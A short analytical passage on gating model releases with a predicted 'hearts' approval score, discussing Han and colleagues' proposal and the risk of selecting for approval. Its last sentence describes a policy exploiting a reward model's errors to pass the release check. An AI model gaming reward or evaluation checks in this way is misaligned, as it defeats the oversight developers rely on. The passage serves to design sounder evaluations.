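Han and colleagues suggest blocking releases that are predicted to reduce hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. If developers always release the version with the most predicted hearts, they are still selecting for whatever earns hearts. Blocking only versions that fall well below the current one keeps hearts from affecting the choice among the rest. The check also becomes less informative if the same heart model supplies the training reward, because a policy that has learned to exploit that model's errors will pass easily.
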